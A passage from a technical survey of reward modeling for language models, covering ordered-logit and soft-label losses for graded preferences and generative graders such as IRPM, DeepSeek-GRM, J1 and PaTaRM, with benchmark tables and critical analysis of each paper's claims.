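Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of the three adjusted losses comes from a model of how annotators choose a level. The developer picks the margins, weights or probabilities by intuition and has to pick them again whenever the scale changes. They propose the ordered-logit model, which statisticians have long used for answers on ordered scales, with its parameters learned together with the reward model.

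Let s now be the first response's score minus the second's, whichever is better, and let the levels run from −3 (the first is much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (the first is much better). Six thresholds, ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, divide the number line into seven intervals, one per level. One can picture an annotator who perceives the true difference s plus some random error, and reports the level of the interval where the result falls. If the error has a logistic distribution, the perceived difference lies below a threshold ζ with probability σ(ζ − s). Subtracting two such probabilities gives the chance of landing between two thresholds:

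P(+k) = σ(ζₖ₊₁ − s) − σ(ζₖ − s)

P(0) = σ(ζ₁ − s) − σ(ζ₋₁ − s)

P(−k) = σ(ζ₋ₖ − s) − σ(ζ₋ₖ₋₁ − s)

The outermost intervals have no outer limit, so ζ₄ is +∞ and ζ₋₄ is −∞. With thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a score difference of 2, the probabilities are:

| Level | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | below −3 | 0.01 |
| −2 | −3 to −1.5 | 0.02 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.11 |
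| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.20 |
| +2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.35 |
| +3 | above 3 | 0.27 |

The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the level the annotator chose. It is 1.04 for +2, 1.31 for +3 and 5.0 for −3.

These probabilities apply to a comparison between two responses. The reward model still outputs one score for each response, not a distribution over quality levels.

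The losses differ most clearly in how they change the scores. The next table shows each loss's push on the gap (the negative derivative of the loss with respect to s) for a pair whose scores already differ by 2. The loss widens the gap when the push is positive and narrows it when the push is negative.

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | +0.12 | +0.12 |
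| Margin of 1 or 3 | +0.27 | +0.73 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | +0.12 | +0.36 |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Ordered logit, thresholds as above | −0.44 | +0.73 |

Only the soft label and the ordered logit narrow the score gap when it is too wide for a slight preference. The margin and the ordered logit have the same effect on "much better". This follows from the ordered-logit model, in which an annotator chooses level k or higher with probability σ(s − ζₖ). The margin loss is therefore the negative log-likelihood of "at least this much better", with the margin as the threshold, and it ignores the upper end of each interval.

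Learning the thresholds removes some guesswork, but the ordered-logit model still makes strong assumptions. It applies one set of thresholds to every annotator and prompt, so "much better" has to mean the same score gap for a poem as for a proof. It also ties the strength of a preference to how widely people share it. If a response only corrects a typo, every annotator might call it slightly better, but with the thresholds in the example, the probability of "slightly better" can never exceed 24%. Like plain preferences, graded comparisons don't provide an acceptance threshold, because the formulas use only score differences.

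### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also test a second loss, which treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question. For a pair at level +2, the score difference should lie above ζ₂ and every lower threshold, and below ζ₃. The all-threshold loss adds a logistic penalty for each of the six:

L = Σₗ −log σ(νₗ · (ζₗ − s))

where νₗ is −1 if s should lie above ζₗ and +1 if it should lie below. A prediction that is several levels off is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so its penalty adds up.

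The formula in *Beyond Binary Preferences* appears to contain an indexing error. It sets νₗ to −1 when l is smaller than the annotator's level z, and to +1 otherwise. That works for negative levels and for 0, but for level +1 it places s below ζ₁, in the interval that the likelihood assigns to level 0. Levels 0 and +1 therefore always get the same loss, level +2 gets the interval meant for +1, and no label places s above ζ₃. In the example, the difference of 2 lies in the interval for +2, but the printed formula gives a lower loss for +3 (1.10) than for +2 (1.60), and a loss of 3.10 for both 0 and +1. Setting νₗ to −1 for l ≤ z when z is positive fixes the problem and lowers the loss for +2 to 1.10.

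The likely cause is the missing ζ₀. Standard ordinal regression numbers its thresholds without a gap, and the paper's proofs also use the standard numbering for positive levels, which conflicts with its likelihood formula. The error may be only in the write-up, but if the training code has it too, the experiments understate how well the all-threshold loss can do.

### Why the scale runs away

With both losses, as with plain Bradley–Terry training, scaling up the scores can keep lowering the loss. Suppose every score difference in the training data lies in the right interval. Multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 keeps each difference in its interval but moves it further from the edges, so the loss falls. In the example, level +2 has a probability of 0.35. Doubling the difference and the thresholds raises it to 0.61, and multiplying them by ten raises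 it to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite scores and thresholds minimize it. A pair in the wrong interval would prevent this, because its loss eventually grows in proportion to the multiplier, but a large network can fit nearly all of its training pairs.

They therefore add a penalty, λ Σ ζₗ², which keeps the thresholds small. This also restrains most of the scores, since the score gap for a pair at level +1 or +2 has to stay between two thresholds. The top interval has no upper end, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the gap for a "much better" pair. In the experiments, the scores still settled with the penalty, but without it, thresholds and scores kept growing throughout training.

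The developer still has to choose settings such as λ. Training was unstable with λ below 0.1, and values above 10 restricted the thresholds too much. At 0.1, the thresholds jumped suddenly between stable phases, and Afsharrad and colleagues excluded versions of the model saved during a jump. λ also affects the scale of the final scores, so a learned threshold of 1.5 has no meaning outside its training run.

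The thresholds are usually symmetric, so that ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ. Swapping the two responses turns s into −s and level +3 into −3. If the order doesn't influence annotators, +3 before the swap must be as probable as −3 after it, so σ(s − ζ₃) = σ(s + ζ₋₃) for every s. This requires ζ₋₃ = −ζ₃, and the same argument then applies to the other thresholds, working inwards. Order may slightly influence real annotators. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found a preference for the second response in 41.6% of pairs and for the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

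### Results on benchmarks and on the labels themselves

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, on HelpSteer2 and on its successor HelpSteer3, and tested each on RewardBench and RM-Bench. That makes 12 settings. The symmetric ordered logit has the best overall score in seven of them. Averaging the published scores gives this ranking:

| Loss | Mean score over 12 settings | Settings where it is best |
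|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 71.1 | 7 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry | 69.4 | 2 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 69.1 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, six separate thresholds | 67.6 | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8 | 1 |

A lead of 1.8 points is encouraging but uncertain, because each result comes from a single training run and runs seem to vary by several points. The symmetric and asymmetric versions differ by only three parameters in a network of billions, and the asymmetric version could learn symmetric thresholds if they fitted best, yet it scores 3.5 points lower on average. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, but unstable training seems a more likely explanation for such a large gap.

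The other comparison comes from a test of robustness to wrong labels, which moved a share of the labels up or down by one level at random and retrained the Llama model on HelpSteer2. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of labels moved, RewardBench scores were 84.3, 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6. The model is unlikely to learn best when every label has been moved, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. The robustness is less surprising given that moving a label by one level never reverses which response is preferred. Replacing labels with random ones did more harm, lowering the score to 80.4 with a quarter of them replaced and to 75.7 with half.

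The main experiments also leave out plain Bradley–Terry training, so they compare ways of using the strength labels without showing how much those labels add.

The ordered logit has a clearer advantage at predicting the annotators' levels. To see whether thresholds have to be part of training, Afsharrad and colleagues took models trained with the three hand-set losses, froze their scores and fitted thresholds afterwards. They then predicted the levels of 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. The first row of the table is an added baseline that always predicts "about equal". Its figures are estimated from the label distribution that Wang and colleagues report.

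| Method | Mean error in levels | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always level 0 | about 1.4 | 22% | 55% |
| Weighted, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordered logit, trained jointly | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Joint training clearly does best and beats a constant guess. All three alternatives do worse than that guess, which suggests a problem with how they were fitted. The likelihood fit adjusted only the thresholds and had no multiplier to rescale the score differences. If a model's differences are ten times too large for the logistic error, moving the thresholds can't correct that. Overfitting probably contributed too, since the margin model was within one level on 77.8% of its training pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues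 tried two other ways of placing the thresholds and found them worse, but their conclusion that later fitting can't recover the strength of preferences is stronger than this test supports.

The labels limit what any method can achieve here. HelpSteer2 annotators could not declare a tie, so a level of 0 comes from averaging and rounding several choices and often means that the annotators disagreed. Wang and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.49 on the raw labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The jointly trained model did better on HelpSteer3, predicting about 55% of levels exactly and 85% to within one level.

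### The claimed fall in the size of errors

Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their method makes errors much less severe. On RewardBench, they looked at pairs where a model scored the rejected response higher and measured the gap between the two scores. The average gap was 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for the symmetric ordered logit, or 87% less.

This comparison depends on the scale of each model's scores. Dividing all of the Bradley–Terry model's scores by 7.6 would also bring its average down to 0.50, without changing any rankings. The ordered-logit model has a penalty that keeps its scale small, while the Bradley–Terry model has no comparable constraint. A fairer test would compare the size of each model's errors with the size of its score gaps on the pairs it ranks correctly.

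The large errors show that the Bradley–Terry model is badly overconfident on those pairs. The gap between two responses' scores is supposed to be the log-odds that one is better than the other, so a gap of 3.83 in favor of the wrong response corresponds to 98% confidence in it. A developer could reduce this overconfidence by dividing the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data.

The number of errors fell from 433 to 282. This is better evidence of an improvement because it doesn't depend on scale, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, while the same method's reported score is 84.3%. The reported score weights four categories equally, which could explain part of the difference. The error analysis may also have used another saved version of the model.

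### Labels as shares of the population

Liu and colleagues keep the soft-label loss and ask when its probabilities would be right. They represent each label as a number Z between 0 and 1, for instance 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". Their one assumption is that the labels are unbiased:

E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x)

The probability on the right is the share of the whole population that prefers y₁. If that share is 80% and annotators can only answer 0 or 1, then 80% should answer 1. If they can also answer 0.5, then 60% might answer 1 and 40% might answer 0.5, which also averages 0.8. The paper calls this the "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was off by only one pound.

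Under this assumption, the number of levels makes no difference with unlimited data, because the soft-label loss is linear in Z and its expected value therefore depends only on the average label. With limited data, however, finer labels are less noisy. For a true share of 80%, a two-level label has a variance of 0.16 and the three-level label just described has a variance of 0.06. A label with levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 can have a variance as low as 0.01.

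Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit pure noise:

Rad = E[ sup_h (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ · ℓ(Zᵢ, h(xᵢ, yᵢ₁, yᵢ₂)) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and the supremum measures how well the best function h matches these signs. A lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A finer label never has a higher complexity than a two-level one, because a weighted coin toss can always turn the finer label into the two-level one. For example, 0.5 becomes 0 or 1 with equal chance. The toss adds noise, and the best fit to noisy labels is on average at least as good as the best fit to the labels with that noise averaged out. The theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't guarantee that finer labels give a better reward model in every case.

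The assumption about annotators is doubtful. "Slightly better" normally describes a difference in quality, and everybody may notice a small improvement. For example, 99% of people might prefer the response with the typo corrected, but a label of 0.75 would teach the model that a quarter of people prefer the typo. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. People may find such percentages hard to judge, and even the researchers have used different ones. The plain-language summary of the 2025 conference version of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% as an example for the same label, which lowers the target gap from 1.1 to 0.4.

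The experiments don't test this assumption, because they involve no human labels. Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to score pairs from a public preference dataset. They converted the score differences into probabilities, then drew labels with two, three or five levels so that the average label always matched the probability. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times on each type of label. The last row shows the results of training on the exact probabilities.

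| Labels | Llama, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma, RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a middle option, and going from three levels to five adds less than a point. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all label types gave accuracies between 93% and 94%. The results support the theorem in a case where its assumption holds by design. The experiment also resembles distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities. The larger model here had already trained on these pairs.

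### Training on tied pairs

A tie has no chosen response, so the plain Bradley–Terry loss can't use it, and developers usually discard such pairs. Wang and colleagues discarded 22% of their pairs this way. With the soft-label loss, a tie gets a label of 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal and rises as they move apart.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect by fixing the training set at 32,768 pairs and varying the share of ties, again with simulated labels:

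| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties fails because giving every response the same score fits the labels perfectly. For the other mixtures, the effect on accuracy is small and, on RewardBench, inconsistent. Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties improve learning, which the held-out pairs support better than RewardBench does. Still, replacing three quarters of the clear preferences with ties barely reduces accuracy, so the ties must provide useful information. A developer who already has tied pairs could add them without removing any clear preferences, which should work better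 than the replacement tested here.

Ties had a much larger effect on how well the predicted probabilities matched those of the 27-billion-parameter model. With 25% ties, the cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors heavily, fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Without ties, the training data contains no examples showing that some gaps should be small.

An older alternative, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, assigns a probability to ties. It adds a parameter κ ≥ 1 to the Bradley–Terry model. The first response wins with probability σ(s − log κ), the second wins with probability σ(−s − log κ), and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Liu and colleagues argue against it because reward models don't need to predict ties, κ requires tuning, and more levels would require more such parameters. But the Rao–Kupper model is a symmetric ordered logit with three levels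 and a threshold of log κ. Afsharrad and colleagues' method extends it to seven levels and learns the thresholds by gradient descent, which largely answers the objection about tuning. Neither group used its reward models for reinforcement learning, so it is still untested whether predicting the levels leads to better policies.

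## Grades written by a language model

A generative grader keeps the language model's ability to write, which a scalar reward model loses, so a developer can use a capable language model as a grader without training it. Training still improves the grades, and since 2025 several groups have trained generative graders with little more than preference pairs.

### From the prompt to the number

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for its grader, which is fairly typical. The prompt lists six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and safety, and describes a scale from 0.0 to 10.0. A grade of 8 to 10 means a flawless or nearly flawless response, 4 to 6 means a partly helpful one with significant flaws, and anything below 1 means a useless or unsafe one. The prompt also warns against judging by length. The user's request and the response follow, and the model has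 to put its critique between one pair of tags and its grade between another.

Because the critique comes first, the grade depends on it:

p(c, s | x, y) = p(c | x, y) · p(s | x, y, c)

Here c is the critique and s is the grade. A short program then converts the text between the grade's tags into a number. If the tags are missing, the response has no grade, so Song and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the training reward of any output in the wrong format.

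A model that samples its tokens at random can give the same response different grades. It may miss an error in one critique and give a 7, then identify the error in another and give a 5. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, hides this variation. A developer can also use the variation by sampling several grades and averaging them.

### Four ways to supervise a grader

The cheapest option is to prompt a language model to grade responses, without using any labels. Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, averages 69.0% accuracy when used this way on RM-Bench, RewardBench, PPE and JudgeBench. JudgeBench contains 350 difficult response pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

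A second option is imitation, in which the developer fine-tunes a smaller model to reproduce critiques and grades written by a stronger one. Song and colleagues cite Auto-J, a grader from 2023, as an example. This requires no human ratings, but the smaller model also learns the stronger one's mistakes.

A language model grader can be trained with reinforcement learning, with the grader itself as the policy. It writes several critiques and grades for the same input, and a rule assigns each one a reward. The rule can compare a grade with a reference rating for that response, or check whether the grades put a preference pair in the right order.

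The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each output's reward with those of the other outputs for the same input:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes outputs with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. The critiques don't need labels, because a critique becomes more likely whenever the grade that follows it receives an above-average reward.

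### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and votes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, train their grader, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, with both imitation and reinforcement learning. It can grade a single response. When there are several, it reads them together but gives each its own whole-number grade, normally from 1 to 10. Before writing its critique, it writes its own criteria for the question, called principles in the paper.

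An early experiment suggested that principles improve a model's grades only if the principles are good. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% with principles that had led to correct grades. The same filtered principles raised Gemma-2-27B's score from 59.1% to 68.0%. But the filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so these gains are probably larger than a developer could get in practice.

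Training has two stages. In the first, an older DeepSeek model writes three sets of principles, critiques and grades for each question. Liu and colleagues discard the sets with wrong grades, and drop a question as too easy if all three are right. They also collect gradings from a prompt that reveals which response is best, although the critiques then sometimes skip the reasoning. They then train Gemma-2-27B to imitate the remaining 186,000 gradings, along with about a million general instruction examples.

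The second stage uses GRPO on 237,000 examples. An output earns +1 if it gives the best response a strictly higher grade than all the others, and −1 otherwise. Some examples contain a single response to a question with a checkable answer. These are labeled 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the grader has to write exactly that number. The reinforcement learning data has no other labels for single responses.

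After both stages, the grader averaged 69.9% on RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB. It averaged 68.8% after the first stage alone, and a version that wrote no principles averaged 67.5%.

Voting adds up several sampled grades for each response. A single grade from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the sum of eight grades has 73 (8 to 80) and the sum of 32 has 289. Two responses that would both get a 7 can therefore end up with different totals, but only if the grades vary from sample to sample. CLoud, which has a numerical output layer, gained just 0.3 points from eight samples because its scores barely changed when its critiques did.

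Liu and colleagues also trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that predicts whether a set of principles and critiques led to a correct grade. The final score is the sum of the grades from the half of the samples that the meta reward model rates highest.

| Method | Samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 67.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 69.9% |
| Voting | 8 | 70.6% |
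| Voting | 32 | 71.0% |
| Voting with the meta reward model | 8 | 72.0% |
| Voting with the meta reward model | 32 | 72.8% |

The paper reports gains of 3.1 points from voting and 4.9 with the meta reward model, both relative to a single randomly sampled grade. A developer who can generate only one grade would use greedy decoding, and the gains over that baseline are 1.1 and 2.9 points.

Much of the improvement comes from the meta reward model, which may be judging the responses itself. When it picked a single grading out of 32, accuracy on PPE Correctness was 65.2%, compared with 60.4% for plain voting. A Bradley–Terry model built from the same base model scored 66.7% on the same benchmark, so scalar models seem to be good at this kind of question.

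Liu and colleagues also conclude that voting can replace a larger model. With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter grader scored 88.5% on RewardBench, while a single greedy grade from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. But the larger model was trained on only 50,000 gradings, without reinforcement learning, so the comparison is biased in favour of voting.

### Turning preference pairs into rewards for single grades

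A preference pair shows which of two responses should get the higher grade, but not what either grade should be. Three methods use this ordering to train a grader that sees only one response at a time.

The simplest approach, from *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), splits each pair into two separate inputs. The model grades each response from 0 to 10 and gets a reward of 1 if the chosen response has the higher grade. The reward for one grade therefore depends heavily on the other. A 7 for the chosen response is rewarded if the rejected response gets a 6 but not if it gets an 8, although the critique behind the 7 is the same.

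IRPM (Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling) and PaTaRM, the method of Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, reduce this noise by comparing each grade with an average. The model samples several grades s₁, s₂, … for the chosen response and t₁, t₂, … for the rejected one. With s̄ and t̄ as the two averages, IRPM's rewards are

- **Chosen response:** +1 if sᵢ > t̄ + δ, otherwise −1
- **Rejected response:** +1 if tⱼ < s̄ − δ, otherwise −1

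where δ is a margin. PaTaRM's rewards are

- **Chosen response:** f(sᵢ − t̄) if sᵢ > t̄, otherwise 0
- **Rejected response:** f(s̄ − tⱼ) if tⱼ < s̄, otherwise 0

The function f is 1.2 for a gap of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. Suppose the chosen response gets grades of 9, 7, 5 and 7, which average 7, and the rejected one gets 6, 7, 5 and 6, which average 6.

| Reward | Chosen: 9, 7, 5, 7 | Rejected: 6, 7, 5, 6 |
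|---|---|---|
| IRPM, δ = 0 | +1, +1, −1, +1 | +1, −1, +1, +1 |
| IRPM, δ = 1 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, +1, −1 |
| PaTaRM | 1.4, 1.2, 0, 1.2 | 1.2, 0, 1.2, 1.2 |

GRPO then compares the rewards within each group of four. With δ = 0, the critique that led to a 5 for the chosen response becomes less likely and the other three become more likely.

Song and colleagues derive their method from the Bradley–Terry model. If grades are random, the probability of preferring the chosen response is the average of σ(s − t) over both distributions, and one can estimate it from G grades per response:

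P ≈ (1/G²) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − tⱼ)

The IRPM paper also tested σ(s − t) directly as the reward, averaging it for each grade over the other group's grades, but training collapsed. This reward keeps rising as the grades move apart, even when they are already in the right order. Against a rejected grade of 3, a 9 gets a reward of 0.998 and a 10 gets 0.999, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into a strong push towards 10. The simpler ±1 rule worked best of the five versions tested. The paper still explains IRPM's success partly by the estimate's convergence to the true preference probability, but that argument applies to the version that collapsed.

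PaTaRM's developers also tried a constant reward of 1.3 for any grade on the right side of the average, and their 8-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training. They attribute the collapse to the constant reward ignoring the size of the gap. But after GRPO's normalization, rewards of 0 and 1.3 are equivalent to rewards of −1 and +1. Apart from the format penalties, this should be the same as IRPM with δ = 0, which Song and colleagues used to train a model of the same size without a collapse. Some other part of PaTaRM's set-up, alone or in combination with the constant reward, more likely caused the collapse.

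A target for the gap may help when it is modest but do harm when it is open-ended. PaTaRM's reward stops growing once the gap exceeds 2 points, and IRPM's margin is at most 1. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

In all three methods, the reward depends only on differences between grades for the same prompt, so preference pairs don't determine the overall level of written grades, just as they don't determine the level of Bradley–Terry scores. The level comes from the starting model and from the descriptions in the grading prompt, such as "excellent" for 8 to 10. This makes the initial grades more meaningful than the initial scores from a new output layer, but training on pairs doesn't test whether their level is right.

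### How well training on pairs works

IRPM raised the average over the four benchmarks from 69.0% to 74.9% for Qwen3-8B, from 72.7% to 76.7% for Qwen3-14B and from 73.8% to 77.2% for Qwen3-32B. Averaging eight grades raised the largest model's score to 81.4%, partly because it nearly eliminated ties.

The training data for these models, HelpSteer3, records how strong each preference is. Song and colleagues used this to remove all pairs where one response was only slightly better, and to set the margin δ to 0 for "better" and 1 for "much better". The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench before training. Training on all the pairs raised this to 70.7%, removing the weak preferences raised it to 72.9%, and adding the margin raised it to 74.0%. About half of the improvement therefore came from using preference strength.

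The paper's largest gain, by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also its least convincing. The model's average rose 24.7 points, from 40.1% to 64.8%, but guessing would give 50%. The untrained model scored well below that, which suggests that many of its outputs had no readable grade. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the same untrained model with another prompt, and their figures for PPE Correctness work out to 55.5% if ties count as half right, compared with 37.7% in IRPM's results. IRPM training brought the model to 54.9% on this test, so it may have learned little here beyond the required format.

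Unlike IRPM, PaTaRM fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning and lets it add criteria for each question to a fixed list. PaTaRM's 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.7% on RM-Bench and 84.3% on RewardBench, nearly the same as IRPM's 77.9% and 85.7%. The added criteria seem to matter little, since RewardBench accuracy was 81.4% with both kinds of criteria, 81.2% with only the generated ones and 80.4% with only the fixed ones.

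Jian and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry models on the same data and base models as their graders. With 8 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model scored 86.3% on RewardBench and the trained grader 84.3%, but on RM-Bench the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.3% and the trained grader 78.7%. Before training, the grader scored 71.0% on RM-Bench. The three models ranked in the same order in IRPM's results. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a Bradley–Terry model built from Qwen3-32B averaged 71.6%, the untrained grader 72.9% and IRPM 77.1%. Some of the advantage over scalar models therefore comes from letting a capable model write, whatever the training method.

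### The same pairs for a pointwise and a pairwise judge

Whitehouse and colleagues trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 preference pairs. The table shows their results on PPE Correctness. A pairwise judge can change its verdict when the responses swap places, so it counts as consistently right only if it picks the better response in both orders. Its ordinary accuracy is the average over the two orders. A pointwise judge can give both responses the same grade, and ordinary accuracy counts such ties as half right.

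| Judge | Consistently right | Changed verdict or tie | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| 8B, pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Whitehouse and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the pointwise judge does clearly better. In the last column, the two formats are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The pointwise judge's advantage is that its verdict can't depend on the order of the responses. On JudgeBench, the smaller pointwise judge was consistently right in 57.7% of cases, compared with 45.4% for the best pairwise one, but with 70 billion parameters both reached 60.0%.

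Training mainly made the smaller pointwise judge less likely to give ties. Before training, it was right in 42.9% of cases and tied in 25.1%. After training, ties fell by 15.7 points, while correct verdicts rose by 10.9 points and wrong verdicts by 4.8. The pairwise version that wrote a score for each response produced larger score gaps between chosen and rejected responses, probably because it could compare them directly.

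### Do graders need ratings for single responses?

Pointwise graders that learn to match human ratings need expensive labels for single responses. Jian and colleagues and Song and colleagues both start from the view that training a pointwise grader normally requires such labels, but prompting a model to grade doesn't require them, and in imitation a stronger model supplies the grades.

The newer methods weaken the claim further. Whitehouse and colleagues used no human labels. For each of 17,000 real user prompts, they made the worse response in the pair by having a model answer a distorted version of the request. For each of 5,000 mathematics problems, they used a wrong solution as the worse response. DeepSeek-GRM needed labels for single responses only where a program could check the answer. PaTaRM is fine-tuned on grades for single responses, but Jian and colleagues build that data from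 preference pairs.

Ratings are therefore no longer necessary for ranking responses to the same prompt, but the evidence is much weaker for acceptance thresholds. Song and colleagues want grades that stay comparable across sets of candidates. Their grades are comparable in this way for a single prompt, because the grader never sees the other candidates, but their benchmarks don't compare responses to different prompts.

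Liu and colleagues report a rare test of whether grades reflect absolute quality. The ReaLMistake benchmark contains one response per prompt, and a grader's score is the chance that it grades a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing would score 50%. Untrained Gemma-2-27B scored 65.8%, a Bradley–Terry model built from it 69.3%, and DeepSeek-GRM 72.2%, or 74.4% with eight votes. Written grades thus carry some information about absolute quality. But DeepSeek-GRM had trained on correct-or-incorrect labels for single responses, so its result doesn't show that training on pairs alone would be enough. The Bradley–Terry model had no such labels and was only 3 points behind, so its offsets for different prompts can't be entirely arbitrary.

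### What the critique adds and what it costs

To test how much the critique helps, Song and colleagues trained a version of their 8-billion-parameter grader that writes only the number. It averaged 71.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 74.0% for the version that writes critiques, and was still 4 points above the untrained grader. Most of the loss came from JudgeBench, where the sampling error is over 2 points. Qwen3 can also reason in a separate passage before it answers, so removing the critique may not have removed all the written reasoning. A grader that writes no critique can also give a score based on the probabilities of the digits instead of writing a single digit.

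The critique also lets a developer see why a response got a low grade, if it reflects the real reasons. When GPT-5 guessed IRPM's grades from the critiques alone, its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual grades. The critiques therefore match the grades closely, but the model could have determined each grade first and written a critique to fit it. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train for faithful explanations.

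A critique can't make up for missing knowledge. DeepSeek-GRM was right on 59.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs by itself and on 91.6% when the prompt included the correct answer. It could usually check a response against a known answer but often couldn't work out the answer itself. Longer reasoning helps mainly on questions that have to be solved step by step. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at much greater length, scored 95.6% on the reasoning part of a 300-question sample from RewardBench but 73.3% on safety.

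The drawback of written grades is that the grader has to generate hundreds of tokens one after another. J1's pointwise judge generates 300 to 400 tokens per response, and most of its pairwise versions generate about 500 per comparison. Judging two responses therefore takes about 700 tokens with the pointwise judge and 500 with a pairwise one. For eight responses, pointwise grading takes about 2,800 tokens, while comparing all 28 pairs once takes about 14,000.

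This is the saving that IRPM aims for. Reinforcement learning often scores eight responses per prompt, which takes IRPM eight gradings. RRM, a pairwise judge, compares each response with four others, for a total of 32 comparisons. Song and colleagues also measured running times on the same hardware, with RM-R1 as the pairwise judge:

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Judging time per policy training step |
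|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM takes longer to train than RM-R1 but saves 39 hours overall, and it would save more if the developer used it to train several policies. The Bradley–Terry model still takes far fewer hours than either.

Policies trained with IRPM's grades also improved. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and did better than with RRM or a Skywork scalar model. Song and colleagues report beating RM-R1 only when they averaged four grades per response, which gave 56.6%. Averaging takes 32 gradings per prompt, as many as RRM's comparisons, so the best result came without the savings in computation.

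## Models that output a distribution over quality levels

A distribution over quality levels shows how probable each grade was, which a single written grade doesn't. For example, two responses might both get a written grade of 7 even though the second most probable grade was 8 for one and 3 for the other. Developers can make a model produce such a distribution in several ways.

### Reading the probabilities of the digits

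OPRM adds no new layer to the language model. Its prompt describes the criteria and a scale on which 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good, and it ends with "Score:". The language model then computes probabilities for the next token. A program picks out those of the nine digits and divides each by their sum:

p(s = i | x, y) = P("i") / Σⱼ P("j"), with j running from 1 to 9

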